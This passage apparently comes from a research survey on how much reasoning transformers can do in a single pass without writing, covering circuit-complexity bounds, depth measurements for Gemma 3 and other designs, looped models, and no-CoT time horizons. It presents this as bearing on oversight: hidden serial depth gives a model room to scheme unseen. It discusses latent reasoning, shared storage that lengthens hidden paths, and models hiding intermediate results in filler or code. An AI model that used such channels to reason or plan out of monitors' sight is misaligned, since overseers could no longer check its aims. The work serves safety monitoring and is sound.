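|---|---|---|
| One box counts and has four updates; the other 36 instructions are irrelevant | 1 | 4 |
| Ten boxes count, with four updates each | 10 | 4 |
| One box counts and has forty updates | 1 | 40 |

Each version of the list has the same number of instructions. Going from one box to ten adds digits to keep track of but leaves each chain at four updates, though adding up the ten results takes a little extra work. Going from four updates to forty lengthens the chain without adding another digit to keep track of. People would probably want a pencil most for the ten boxes. If serial steps force a model to write, a model that answers immediately should do much better on the ten boxes than on the forty updates, and writing should help most with the forty updates.

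Researchers need at least two scores for each version of the test, one when the model must answer immediately and one when it can write first. The difference shows how much writing helps that model. Stronger evidence that the writing is necessary would also require training a model to answer immediately. A separate run could let the model choose how much to write, as Risko and Dunn's participants could. Comparing how much it writes with how much the writing helps would show whether it writes out of need or habit.

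Researchers would also have to check that the model is doing the right task. Hu and Lewis's method suits this well. If a model told to apply forty updates gives the answer that would follow from thirty-nine, it has probably lost its place, and scoring answers only as right or wrong would not reveal that.

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) builds on the operation span test, in which people check sums while remembering words, to study how models understand sentences under load. Researchers could similarly have a model remember words while it follows a chain of updates, which would add load without making the chain longer. Timing people on each version would also be useful, because researchers use human working time to measure no-CoT time horizons, and a task can take people a long time because of either its load or its number of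 steps.

The hardest part is choosing the instructions. Given forty instructions to add a number, a network can reach the total in about six rounds instead of forty steps by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

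## Tracking shuffled objects: a task too long for a single pass

Additions are easy to combine because their order doesn't matter. Theorists who want a task where order does matter use a version of the shell game. Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction is to swap the cups in two positions. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves the cup that began in position 1 to position 3, but making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2.

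A person can follow one cup through any number of swaps by keeping a finger on it. A longer list of swaps therefore adds serial steps but no memory load, as with the forty updates to a single digit. Complexity theory has a fairly precise result about this task.

### Circuits and their depth

Complexity theorists often describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take in some bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so depth measures the longest run of serial steps. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

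Three classes of problem are relevant to tracking the cups. In all three, the amount of work must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, meaning a depth that doesn't grow with the length of the input. The gates can read any number of inputs at once, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count, which makes it possible to sort, multiply and divide in TC0, even though the schoolbook method of multiplication passes carries from one column to the next.

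NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels, but its gates read only two inputs each. P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, with no limit on depth. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P.

A transformer that answers in a single pass stays within TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and then stacks the layers. Majority gates can do the averaging over all tokens that attention requires. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so the depth of the whole circuit doesn't either. The proof lets the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the input. With a fixed number of bits, the transformer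 falls into AC0, a weaker class that has no majority gates and can't even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

### Why five cups and not four

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be translated into tracking rearrangements of five objects, using only a very shallow circuit. This makes the tracking problem NC1-complete. If constant-depth circuits could track five objects through any number of rearrangements, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the class of problems they can solve would equal NC1. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements and answer in a single pass.

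Limiting the moves to swaps doesn't make the task easier, since four swaps are enough to produce any rearrangement of five cups. Asking about only one cup doesn't either, because a network that could track any one cup could track all five in parallel at the same depth.

A constant-depth method exists for tracking four cups. The rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group, which means they can be broken down into a few stages within which order doesn't matter, so a circuit can handle each stage by counting. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) traces this method to a decomposition theorem from 1965 and notes that constant-depth transformers can carry it out. The breakdown first fails at five objects. Someone watching a shell game would find five cups little harder than four, so human difficulty is a poor guide to whether a task can be broken down this way.

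### Sixteen swaps in four rounds

Here is a list of sixteen swaps, in which 1-2 means "swap the cups in positions 1 and 2":

1-2, 2-3, 4-5, 1-4, 3-5, 1-2, 2-4, 3-4, 1-5, 2-3, 1-4, 4-5, 2-5, 1-3, 3-4, 2-3

Someone who follows the cup from position 1 makes sixteen updates, one after another, and finds it in position 3 at the end. But eight people could share the work. Each takes two consecutive swaps and works out where that pair would send a cup from each of the five positions. They can do this at the same time, because none of them needs to know what happened earlier. This leaves eight combined moves, and combining consecutive moves in pairs leaves four, then two, then one. The table starts after the second round.

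| Swaps combined | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 13 to 16 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 to 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 to 16 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Each later row requires two lookups per cup. Swaps 1 to 4 move a cup from position 1 to position 3, and swaps 5 to 8 move a cup from 3 to 5, so swaps 1 to 8 move it from 1 to 5. This works because the result depends on the order of the swaps but not on how they are grouped.

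The shortcut takes fewer serial steps but more total work, because whoever handles swaps 9 to 12 doesn't know where the cup will be by then and has to work out the result for all five positions. That trade-off suits a transformer but not a person.

A list of 32 swaps takes five rounds and a list of 1,024 takes ten, so the depth needed grows much more slowly than the length of the list. But the number of rounds still grows without limit, while a given transformer has a fixed number of layers, so this method doesn't show that tracking the five cups is in TC0.

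In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out how many layers the method needs for any task with a fixed set of states, such as the 120 arrangements of five cups. Their design uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for a list of n moves, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is four layers for each round plus five more, so 16 swaps need 21 layers and each doubling of the list adds four. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and about 440,000, which match the formula without rounding.) Adding width is far less effective than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 unless its width grows faster than any polynomial.

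Training may not find a design that works on paper, so they also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. They recorded how far into a sequence the best model at each size remained at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the design. In six-layer models, doubling the width extended the distance by only about seven moves.

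He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with smaller networks. Without writing anything, a two-layer network could follow about 8 moves, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line predicts about 31 moves for an eight-layer model. The teams measured success differently, but a gap that wide suggests that depth alone doesn't determine how many moves a trained network can follow.

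### What written steps add

The other way for a model to get more depth is to write out its reasoning. How much this adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n adds at most slightly to what a transformer can compute, and they could not name a reasoning problem that so few steps would help solve. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such transformers stay in the complexity class they were in without the steps, because a few tokens hold very little information. For example, a model that writes ten tokens using two symbols has only 1,024 possible chains. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep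 the one in which each token is what the transformer would have written after the tokens before it.

Ten more rounds of layers can therefore do something that ten more tokens can't, because layers don't have to squeeze their results into tokens.

If the model can write out a number of steps proportional to n, tracking the cups becomes easy. It writes down the arrangement after each swap, so it has to apply only one swap per pass. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, one or two layers are enough for this. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper shows more generally that this many steps can handle any task with a fixed set of states. It also gives an upper limit, since an ordinary computer needs only roughly n² time to do anything a transformer can do with that many steps.

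The results of He and colleagues' experiment with small transformers match this prediction. The models that had learned to write the running result solved every list, including the longest, which had 128 moves. When the team replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

A polynomial number of steps lets a transformer solve exactly the problems in P. The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a simple computer that moves back and forth along a tape. Each written token records one step, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's position, then looks up the last thing the machine wrote there. Li and colleagues prove a related result, that T written steps are enough to compute anything a circuit with T gates can,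 even if the transformer's numbers have a fixed precision.

These proofs use a slightly idealized transformer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, for instance, each attention head divides its attention equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

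### Steps that don't combine

Pairing works for the cups because any sequence of swaps amounts to one of 120 rearrangements, and five numbers are enough to describe each one. In other tasks, the combined effect of the steps has no such compact summary.

Li and colleagues tested iterated squaring, a task that involves squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeating. Sixteen of these steps are equivalent to raising the original number to the power of 65,536 and keeping the remainder, but this saves no work because the usual way to compute that is to square sixteen times. Cryptographers rely on the belief that nobody can compute it much faster when the divisor is the product of two large secret primes, even with many computers working in parallel.

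Another of their tasks gives the model a circuit and its inputs and asks for the output. This problem is P-complete, so every problem in P can be translated into it. Working out everything that follows from a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is also P-complete, and it looks much more like reasoning. If a modest amount of extra depth were enough to solve either problem, it would be enough for every problem in P. Every efficient computation could then be made highly parallel, which few theorists expect.

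Checking whether a route connects two points in a network lies somewhere in between. A transformer can find which points are within one step of each other, then two, then four, and so on, much as it can pair up swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 design for this needs only 32 layers for 128 points, but it also needs an extra token for every combination of three points, about two million in all. A model with few layers can therefore still do a very large amount of parallel work.

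Li and colleagues trained small transformers on three serial tasks (the circuit task, iterated squaring and permutations) and on a form of addition that one wide step can handle. On the serial tasks, transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed altogether. Those that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

### How short the text can be

Establishing how much a model must write requires a proof that no shorter text would be enough. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives such lower bounds for a simplified model of attention and notes that few are known. The result about logarithmic steps directly implies one, which is that any problem outside TC0 needs a chain that grows faster than the logarithm of the input length. This minimum is far below one written step per swap.

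An early bound applied to chains of lookups, such as finding the city where someone was born, then the country that city is in. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved that a single transformer layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as √(n/Hdp), where n is the number of items each lookup chooses from, H is the number of attention heads, d is the size of the network's internal vectors and p is the precision in bits. With 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits, the expression reaches 1 only at about two million items. The proof also covers only a single layer, and real models have many.

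In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved much stronger bounds without any unproved assumption. They showed that when each attention head attends to exactly one token, the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the input length on several tasks. These include finding the median of a list, computing the middle digit of a product, and determining whether a string has an odd number of ones (parity).

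The proof for parity fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them whatever the other bits are. Every number inside the network, and every token the model writes, then depends on only a few of the bits that are still free. Fixing those few bits for each token therefore determines the whole chain, including the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, some bits remain free, and changing them can't affect the answer. But changing any single bit changes the parity, so a chain that short can't always give the right answer.

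Amiri and colleagues found that, for tasks with a fixed set of states, a transformer needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the length of the input. Tracking five cups requires written steps. So does tracking two cups if each instruction is either "swap" or "leave", because that task is equivalent to parity. But a transformer with ordinary attention can in principle solve parity in one pass by counting, so the bound is informative about attention that looks at one token at a time and much less so about the attention in actual language models. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could still learn in training.

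In the experiments, ordinary trained transformers still solved parity when they wrote down only every third running result, but they usually failed when they skipped more.

He and colleagues tried the same thing with five objects, and skipping any results reduced accuracy to chance. They present this as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input. The result doesn't establish that, because their four-layer networks could follow about thirty moves in one pass when trained with the right answer at every position. A network of that depth has the capacity to combine two moves, so it more likely failed because it didn't learn how to do so from shortened chains.

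### From growing lists to a particular model

Tracking five shuffled cups in a single pass is provably impossible for some weaker kinds of transformer, such as those whose attention heads each look at one token or whose numbers have a fixed precision. For transformers that can count, the result assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, which nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 and P might be equal. A fixed number of layers could then, with enough width, solve every problem that a polynomial number of written steps can.

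He and colleagues listed the question as open in September 2026, and none of the forty theory entries in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list from October, mentions it in its title. It may not stay open for long. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a run of AI-written proofs that certain problems require at least a given amount of computation, a kind of result theorists had struggled to prove for decades. One settles exactly how much computation it takes to multiply matrices, a problem Aaronson had expected to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in the field.

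Most of these results also concern the worst case, so a shallow network might fail only on rare, contrived lists. For five objects, He and colleagues rule this out, if the two classes differ, by building on a theorem that Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola published in 2013. The proof starts with any list of moves, however contrived, and inserts a random rearrangement followed by its reverse between each move and the next. The two cancel, so the cups still end up in the same places. The proof then merges each rearrangement and each reverse with the move beside it. With a little extra scrambling at the two ends, which is easy to undo afterwards, the new list looks like any random list. A network that does well on random lists could therefore solve the contrived one by solving its randomized version, and with enough different randomized versions, even a slight advantage over guessing would be enough.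 So a shallow network can do no better than guess on long random lists. Most tasks have no known way to randomize them like this, and Amiri and colleagues leave the average case for future work.

The proofs also describe what happens as lists grow without limit, so we can infer little from them about any one length. There are ten possible swaps of five cups, so there are only 10,000 lists of four swaps, and a shallow network could store all the answers. For this reason, He and colleagues have to fix the depth and size of their circuits before letting the list grow.

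Nor does a model's failure show that it has too few layers. He and colleagues gave the five-object task to the open Qwen3 language models as a series of rotations of an object with sixty possible orientations. The prompt explained what each rotation did. Without written reasoning, none of the models got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. Yet the largest, Qwen3-32B, has 64 layers, and Merrill and Sabharwal's design would need only 61 to follow more than 16,000 moves. The models did just as badly on two similar tasks that constant-depth circuits can solve. They probably failed because they had too little training on such tasks, rather than too few layers, since even with a chain of thought Qwen3-32B got only 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight.

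## Counting the steps a model can take unseen: Gemma 3

To judge how much a particular model can do between one written token and the next, a developer needs a figure for that model, which proofs about ever-growing lists don't provide. A count of layers is ambiguous, because designers group operations into layers in different ways and it isn't clear whether a step that only rescales some numbers should count as a layer. In March 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed counting the steps in an equivalent circuit instead, and worked out the count for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They chose circuits partly because complexity theory already connects circuit depth with planning. For example, shallow circuits probably can't find the best plan in a standard model of decisions under uncertainty.

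### How the count works

The gates in these circuits work on whole numbers and decimals instead of single bits. Some gates combine two numbers by adding them, multiplying them, or taking the larger or smaller one. Others transform a single number with a function that is smooth except at certain breakpoints, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Every gate counts as one step, even though a chip needs many smaller steps to multiply two numbers. The number of smaller steps depends on the numbers' precision, which is fixed in the definition.

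Many circuits can compute the same function, so a network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest one. The definition also limits the circuit's size to a fixed power of the number of parameters, the values a network learns in training. Without that limit, a huge table of answers to every possible input would make any network count as shallow.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to another with no readable point in between. For an ordinary model, this is the depth of its deepest single pass, however much it writes.

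Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the algorithm from Brown-Cohen and colleagues measures the depth of the circuit implied by the network's design. It starts at a readable point, follows the connections until it reaches other readable points, adds up the depth of the operations along each path, and keeps the largest total. An operation on many numbers counts as more than one step. For example, adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

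They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add the results | Apply ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is nine steps. The first layer has nothing to add because it receives only one number, while the other two layers each add four numbers in two rounds. Widening both hidden layers to eight units would double how many numbers each sum includes but add only one round per sum, for a total of 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units to the original network instead would bring the total to 13.

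### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the calculations from Gemma 3's code, then checked them by hand. In the formulas, T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
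| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The full context length is about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

The 20 in the last formula comes from ten of the 27B model's 62 layers, in which attention covers the whole text. Each of these layers computes two sums over all T tokens. One adds up the raw attention weights so that the layer can scale them to a total of one, and the other adds up the information from each token in proportion to its weight. Doubling the text adds one round to each sum, so the ten layers together add 20 steps. The other 52 layers attend only to a window of about a thousand tokens, so lengthening the text beyond that adds no steps in them.

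At the full length of 128,000 tokens, the text contributes only 340 of the 11,662 steps. Each of the 52 layers with a limited window contributes 185, so adding one such layer increases the depth as much as making the text about 600 times longer.

By the same formulas, 89 of those 185 steps only rescale numbers to a standard size, which keeps the network stable. A model with a depth of 11,662 can't carry out a plan with anywhere near 11,662 steps.

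### How depth depends on the design

The same method shows how depth grows in other kinds of network. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of values in each token's list.

| Design | What carries unread information forward | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Attention, one layer up at a time | L × (log T + log D) |
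| Recurrent network | A state that each layer passes from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | Final activations that go back in as the next input | L × number of latent steps × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Stored activations that later runs read and rewrite | No limit from L, T and D |

A path through a recurrent network's grid of tokens and layers can move up a layer or along to the next token, and each move adds computation. With L layers and T tokens, a path can make at most L moves up and T moves along. With 62 layers and 128,000 tokens, nearly all the depth would come from moves to the next token.

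Some networks that people call recurrent are shallower than this. Mamba, a design that usually passes a hidden state from token to token, is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, according to Sheffield and colleagues. Its updates can be combined in parallel, much like the swaps of the cups, so the shallowest circuit doesn't have to apply them one at a time.

In a continuous latent chain of thought, such as Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its final activations straight back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps have a thousand times the depth of one pass, which would be more than eleven million for a model like Gemma 3 27B. With persistent memory, the length of the current task doesn't limit the depth, because the model may be reading the results of computation that no one read in any number of earlier tasks.

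Mixture-of-experts models change depth less directly. Each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts work in parallel, so a designer can add parameters without adding steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested a model that has 91 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token. Using an automatic calculator, they got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They concluded that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth.

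That comparison is loose, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and Gemma had 48. They also measured it on 512 tokens, though text length makes little difference. Designers can use a mixture of experts to build a large model with few layers, but they can also build one with many.

The newer Gemma 4 models appear to show the opposite because the calculator overstates the depth of the mixture-of-experts model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) used the same calculator and reports 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary one with 31 billion. The first figure includes a step that sorts tokens by expert so that each expert can process its tokens in a batch. The model later puts the tokens back in order, so the sorting saves time but adds nothing to the true depth.

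### Slack in the figure

All these figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3, the automatic calculator gives bounds 27% to 29% higher than the hand calculations, because it misses shortcuts such as folding a final addition into a longer sum. But it takes seconds instead of hours, and a developer can use it before training because it needs only the model's code.

The hand calculations also leave a lot of room for lower counts. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety group Redwood Research, calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, which merges several small operations into one. They also pack two of the model's 16-bit numbers into one value and do much of the rescaling in parallel with other operations. Both calculations describe the same model, so depths are comparable only when they are counted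 the same way. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

Some deep computations also can't do any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers, and it runs this procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes about 100 steps, which adds 12,200 to the total even though these steps use no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps a flaw in their definition. Without them, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

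Even a tight bound would not show how much of its depth a trained model uses. Training can increase what a model does internally without changing its depth. This happened when the two-layer transformer learned to multiply without written working, and a developer who tracked only depth would have missed it.

### What counts as readable

The choice of readable points affects the result more than any of this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can use its contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask what training optimized that point for, such as imitating human text.

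DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, shows how much can depend on this. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over as many as 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens, along with a list of numbers for each position that blends the tokens it considers likely. If those lists are unreadable, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If they are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The larger figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

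To find out which figure was fairer, Engels and colleagues reduced each blend to its most likely tokens. Keeping the top eight, or only those with a probability of at least 3%, was enough to match the original model on tests of mathematics, science and coding. The tokens that passed the 3% threshold were mostly guesses at the final text. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. This is good evidence that the blends contained little hidden reasoning on ordinary tasks. But the tests measured average performance, and they acknowledge that their case is "not airtight" and that different training could make the blends harder to read.

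Sheffield and colleagues would count DiffusionGemma as deep all the same. They want a rule that people can apply before training, from the design and the training plan alone, so they don't rely on tests of the finished model. Under their rule, a point is readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which has three requirements:

- The model must have begun by learning to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code and images count as well as prose.
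- Its possible outputs must not have grown beyond that material. This excludes COCONUT's activations, blends of several tokens, and new tokens that the model invents meanings for.
- Nobody may have modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Otherwise a designer could translate activations into text and back at every step, and call the result readable.

They add that training must not send corrections backward through the readable point the way it does through a network's layers. That would adjust the text to suit the next stage of computation, regardless of what the text means to people.

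The two teams therefore disagree about some designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider blends of tokens readable if training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues disagree, because a model never sees such blends when it learns from human text.

Even under the stricter rule, an ordinary chain of thought counts as readable if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish, and the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will remain. They also worry that requiring legible text would push developers to train models to write clean English, which might look better while revealing less. The measure can therefore detect a worrying change of design but not a gradual loss of meaning in the text.

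Depth has a fairly steady baseline for detecting changes in design. Sheffield and colleagues find that among open models, it grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training budgets keep growing at their historical rate, depth would double only every three to four years. They estimate a depth of no more than 17,000 for every open model that reasons in text. A switch to latent reasoning would stand out clearly against that, which is one reason Redwood Research proposes the measure as a baseline for companies that disclose their designs.

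### Loops that share stored attention data

A looped transformer can raise depth more gradually. It runs the whole stack of layers k times for each token, which multiplies the depth by k, so going from one loop to two adds as much depth as several years of the usual growth.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, and a version that went through the looped layers only once. After the same amount of training text, Huginn using 32 loops solved 9% to 10% of a set of school mathematics problems, depending on how strict the marking was, while the single-pass version solved about 2%. Both could write out their working. The loops evidently helped, though Huginn also used much more computation.

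Multiplying by k assumes that information can get from a late loop back to an early one only through the text. Whether that holds depends on how the model stores data for attention. As a transformer processes a token, it saves numbers from each layer, called keys and values, for use in processing later tokens. If a looped model saves a separate set for each loop, the first loop at a new token reads only what first loops saved at earlier tokens, and depth stays within the limit.

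Separate sets take up a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also tried reusing the space. With room for 16 loops, the 17th overwrites what the first saved, the 18th overwrites what the second saved, and so on. Suppose the model runs 32 loops per token. At the next token, the first loop reads the 17th loop's data, which has replaced the first loop's. The model can then build on that data for another 16 loops and save the result in the same place, where the first loop at the following token will read it.

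Each new token can therefore extend the hidden path by 16 loops. Over 1,000 tokens, the path could be about 16,000 loops long, even though no token received more than 32. The model would still have to write something at every step, but the words could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that this kind of sharing makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so limiting the loops per token doesn't limit the depth of a whole answer. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but such a figure is reassuring only if it covers the whole answer.

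Geiping and colleagues also describe a more direct route, in which the model starts each token from the final hidden state of the previous token instead of from random numbers. This typically saved one or two loops per token, so the model benefited somewhat from the state it carried over.

This doesn't show that Huginn reasoned along such a path. The researchers trained it without shared storage and switched sharing on afterwards to save memory. Sharing didn't lower its score on a test of conversation (5.86 with room for only four loops, compared with 5.63 normally), but the test didn't require long hidden calculations. Training a model to use the long path would probably be slow, because the model would have to finish its loops on earlier tokens before starting on the next one. Transformers largely replaced recurrent networks because they avoid that wait in training.

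## How long a task models can do without writing

A network's depth shows how many steps it has room for, but not how many it has learned to use. A more direct way to measure what a model can do without writing is to give it increasingly hard problems, let it write only the answer, and see when it fails. Researchers usually express difficulty as the time a person would need. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it solves half the time without written reasoning.

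### Easy mathematics, answered at once

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (December 2025) tested models on easy mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Greenblatt was interested in this because a model that can reason well without text has more room to scheme, which means hiding its own aims from the people overseeing it.

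The human times in this test are estimates by Opus 4.5, not measurements. Greenblatt let the model think at length and asked it how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an invitational contest for strong high-school mathematicians in the US. The estimates looked roughly reasonable to Greenblatt, who said real human times would be better.

If Opus 4.5's time estimates were all double the true times, the true horizon would be under two minutes, but the nine-month doubling time would still be right, because every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor. The doubling time would be wrong only if that factor differed between long and short problems.

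The time estimate also depends on who is imagined doing the task. A problem that takes an AIME participant three and a half minutes might take most adults half an hour, or they might not solve it at all. UK AISI's mathematics test likewise based its times on students who are good at competition mathematics. No model that the institute tested before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got beyond about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

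### The curve behind the number

Greenblatt borrowed the method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had used it to measure how long a software task an agent can complete with no limit on how much it writes. The researcher plots how long each task takes a human on a logarithmic scale, marks whether the model succeeded, and fits a logistic curve to estimate the model's chance of success, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

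Such a curve has two parameters, the horizon and the slope, which measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If d is the number of doublings from the horizon to the task's length, and s is the slope, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(s × d)). For example, a model with a horizon of four minutes and a slope of 0.6 would have these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Doublings from the horizon | Chance of success |
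|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | −3 | 86% |
| 1 minute | −2 | 77% |
| 2 minutes | −1 | 65% |
| 4 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 1 | 35% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 23% |
| 32 minutes | 3 | 14% |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 8% |

A model with a "four-minute horizon" still solves about one in seven tasks that take a person half an hour. On this curve, its chance of success doesn't drop to 1% until the tasks take a person more than 13 hours. A fitted curve isn't reliable that far out, but a developer who wants to know which plans a model could not work out without writing down its reasoning needs that part of the curve.

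A slope of 0.6 is not unusually gentle compared with slopes on tasks that allow writing. On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of four minutes would solve 23% of the half-hour tasks.

The danger of a 14% chance of success at a half-hour task depends on what produces it. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a model that gets ten tries will succeed at least once 78% of the time. If the model always solves one kind of half-hour task and never the others, more tries won't help it, but anyone who relies on the horizon will be wrong about that kind every time. The curve looks the same in both cases. But a scheme that needs twenty unwritten steps in a row to go right would usually fail, even with a small failure rate per step.

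Inaccurate time labels may also explain part of the gentle slope. If some tasks labelled as half an hour really take five minutes, the model will appear to solve more half-hour tasks than it does, and the curve will look flatter than it is.

### Forty-three benchmarks

A much larger study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (known as *Think Fast*), followed in June 2026. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues, including Greenblatt, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions in all. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, the use of software tools, and safety-related tasks such as reasoning about scheming and hiding messages in ordinary text.

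It is easy to stop a model from writing out its reasoning when the answer is a single letter or number. The team wrote a prompt for each benchmark and restricted the output format to leave no room for reasoning. Keeping reasoning out is harder when the answer is long. A model that has to write a program can reason in the comments, so the prompt for one test of command-line work banned comments and any planning inside print statements or strings. The model could still write lines of code that do nothing except hold its intermediate results.

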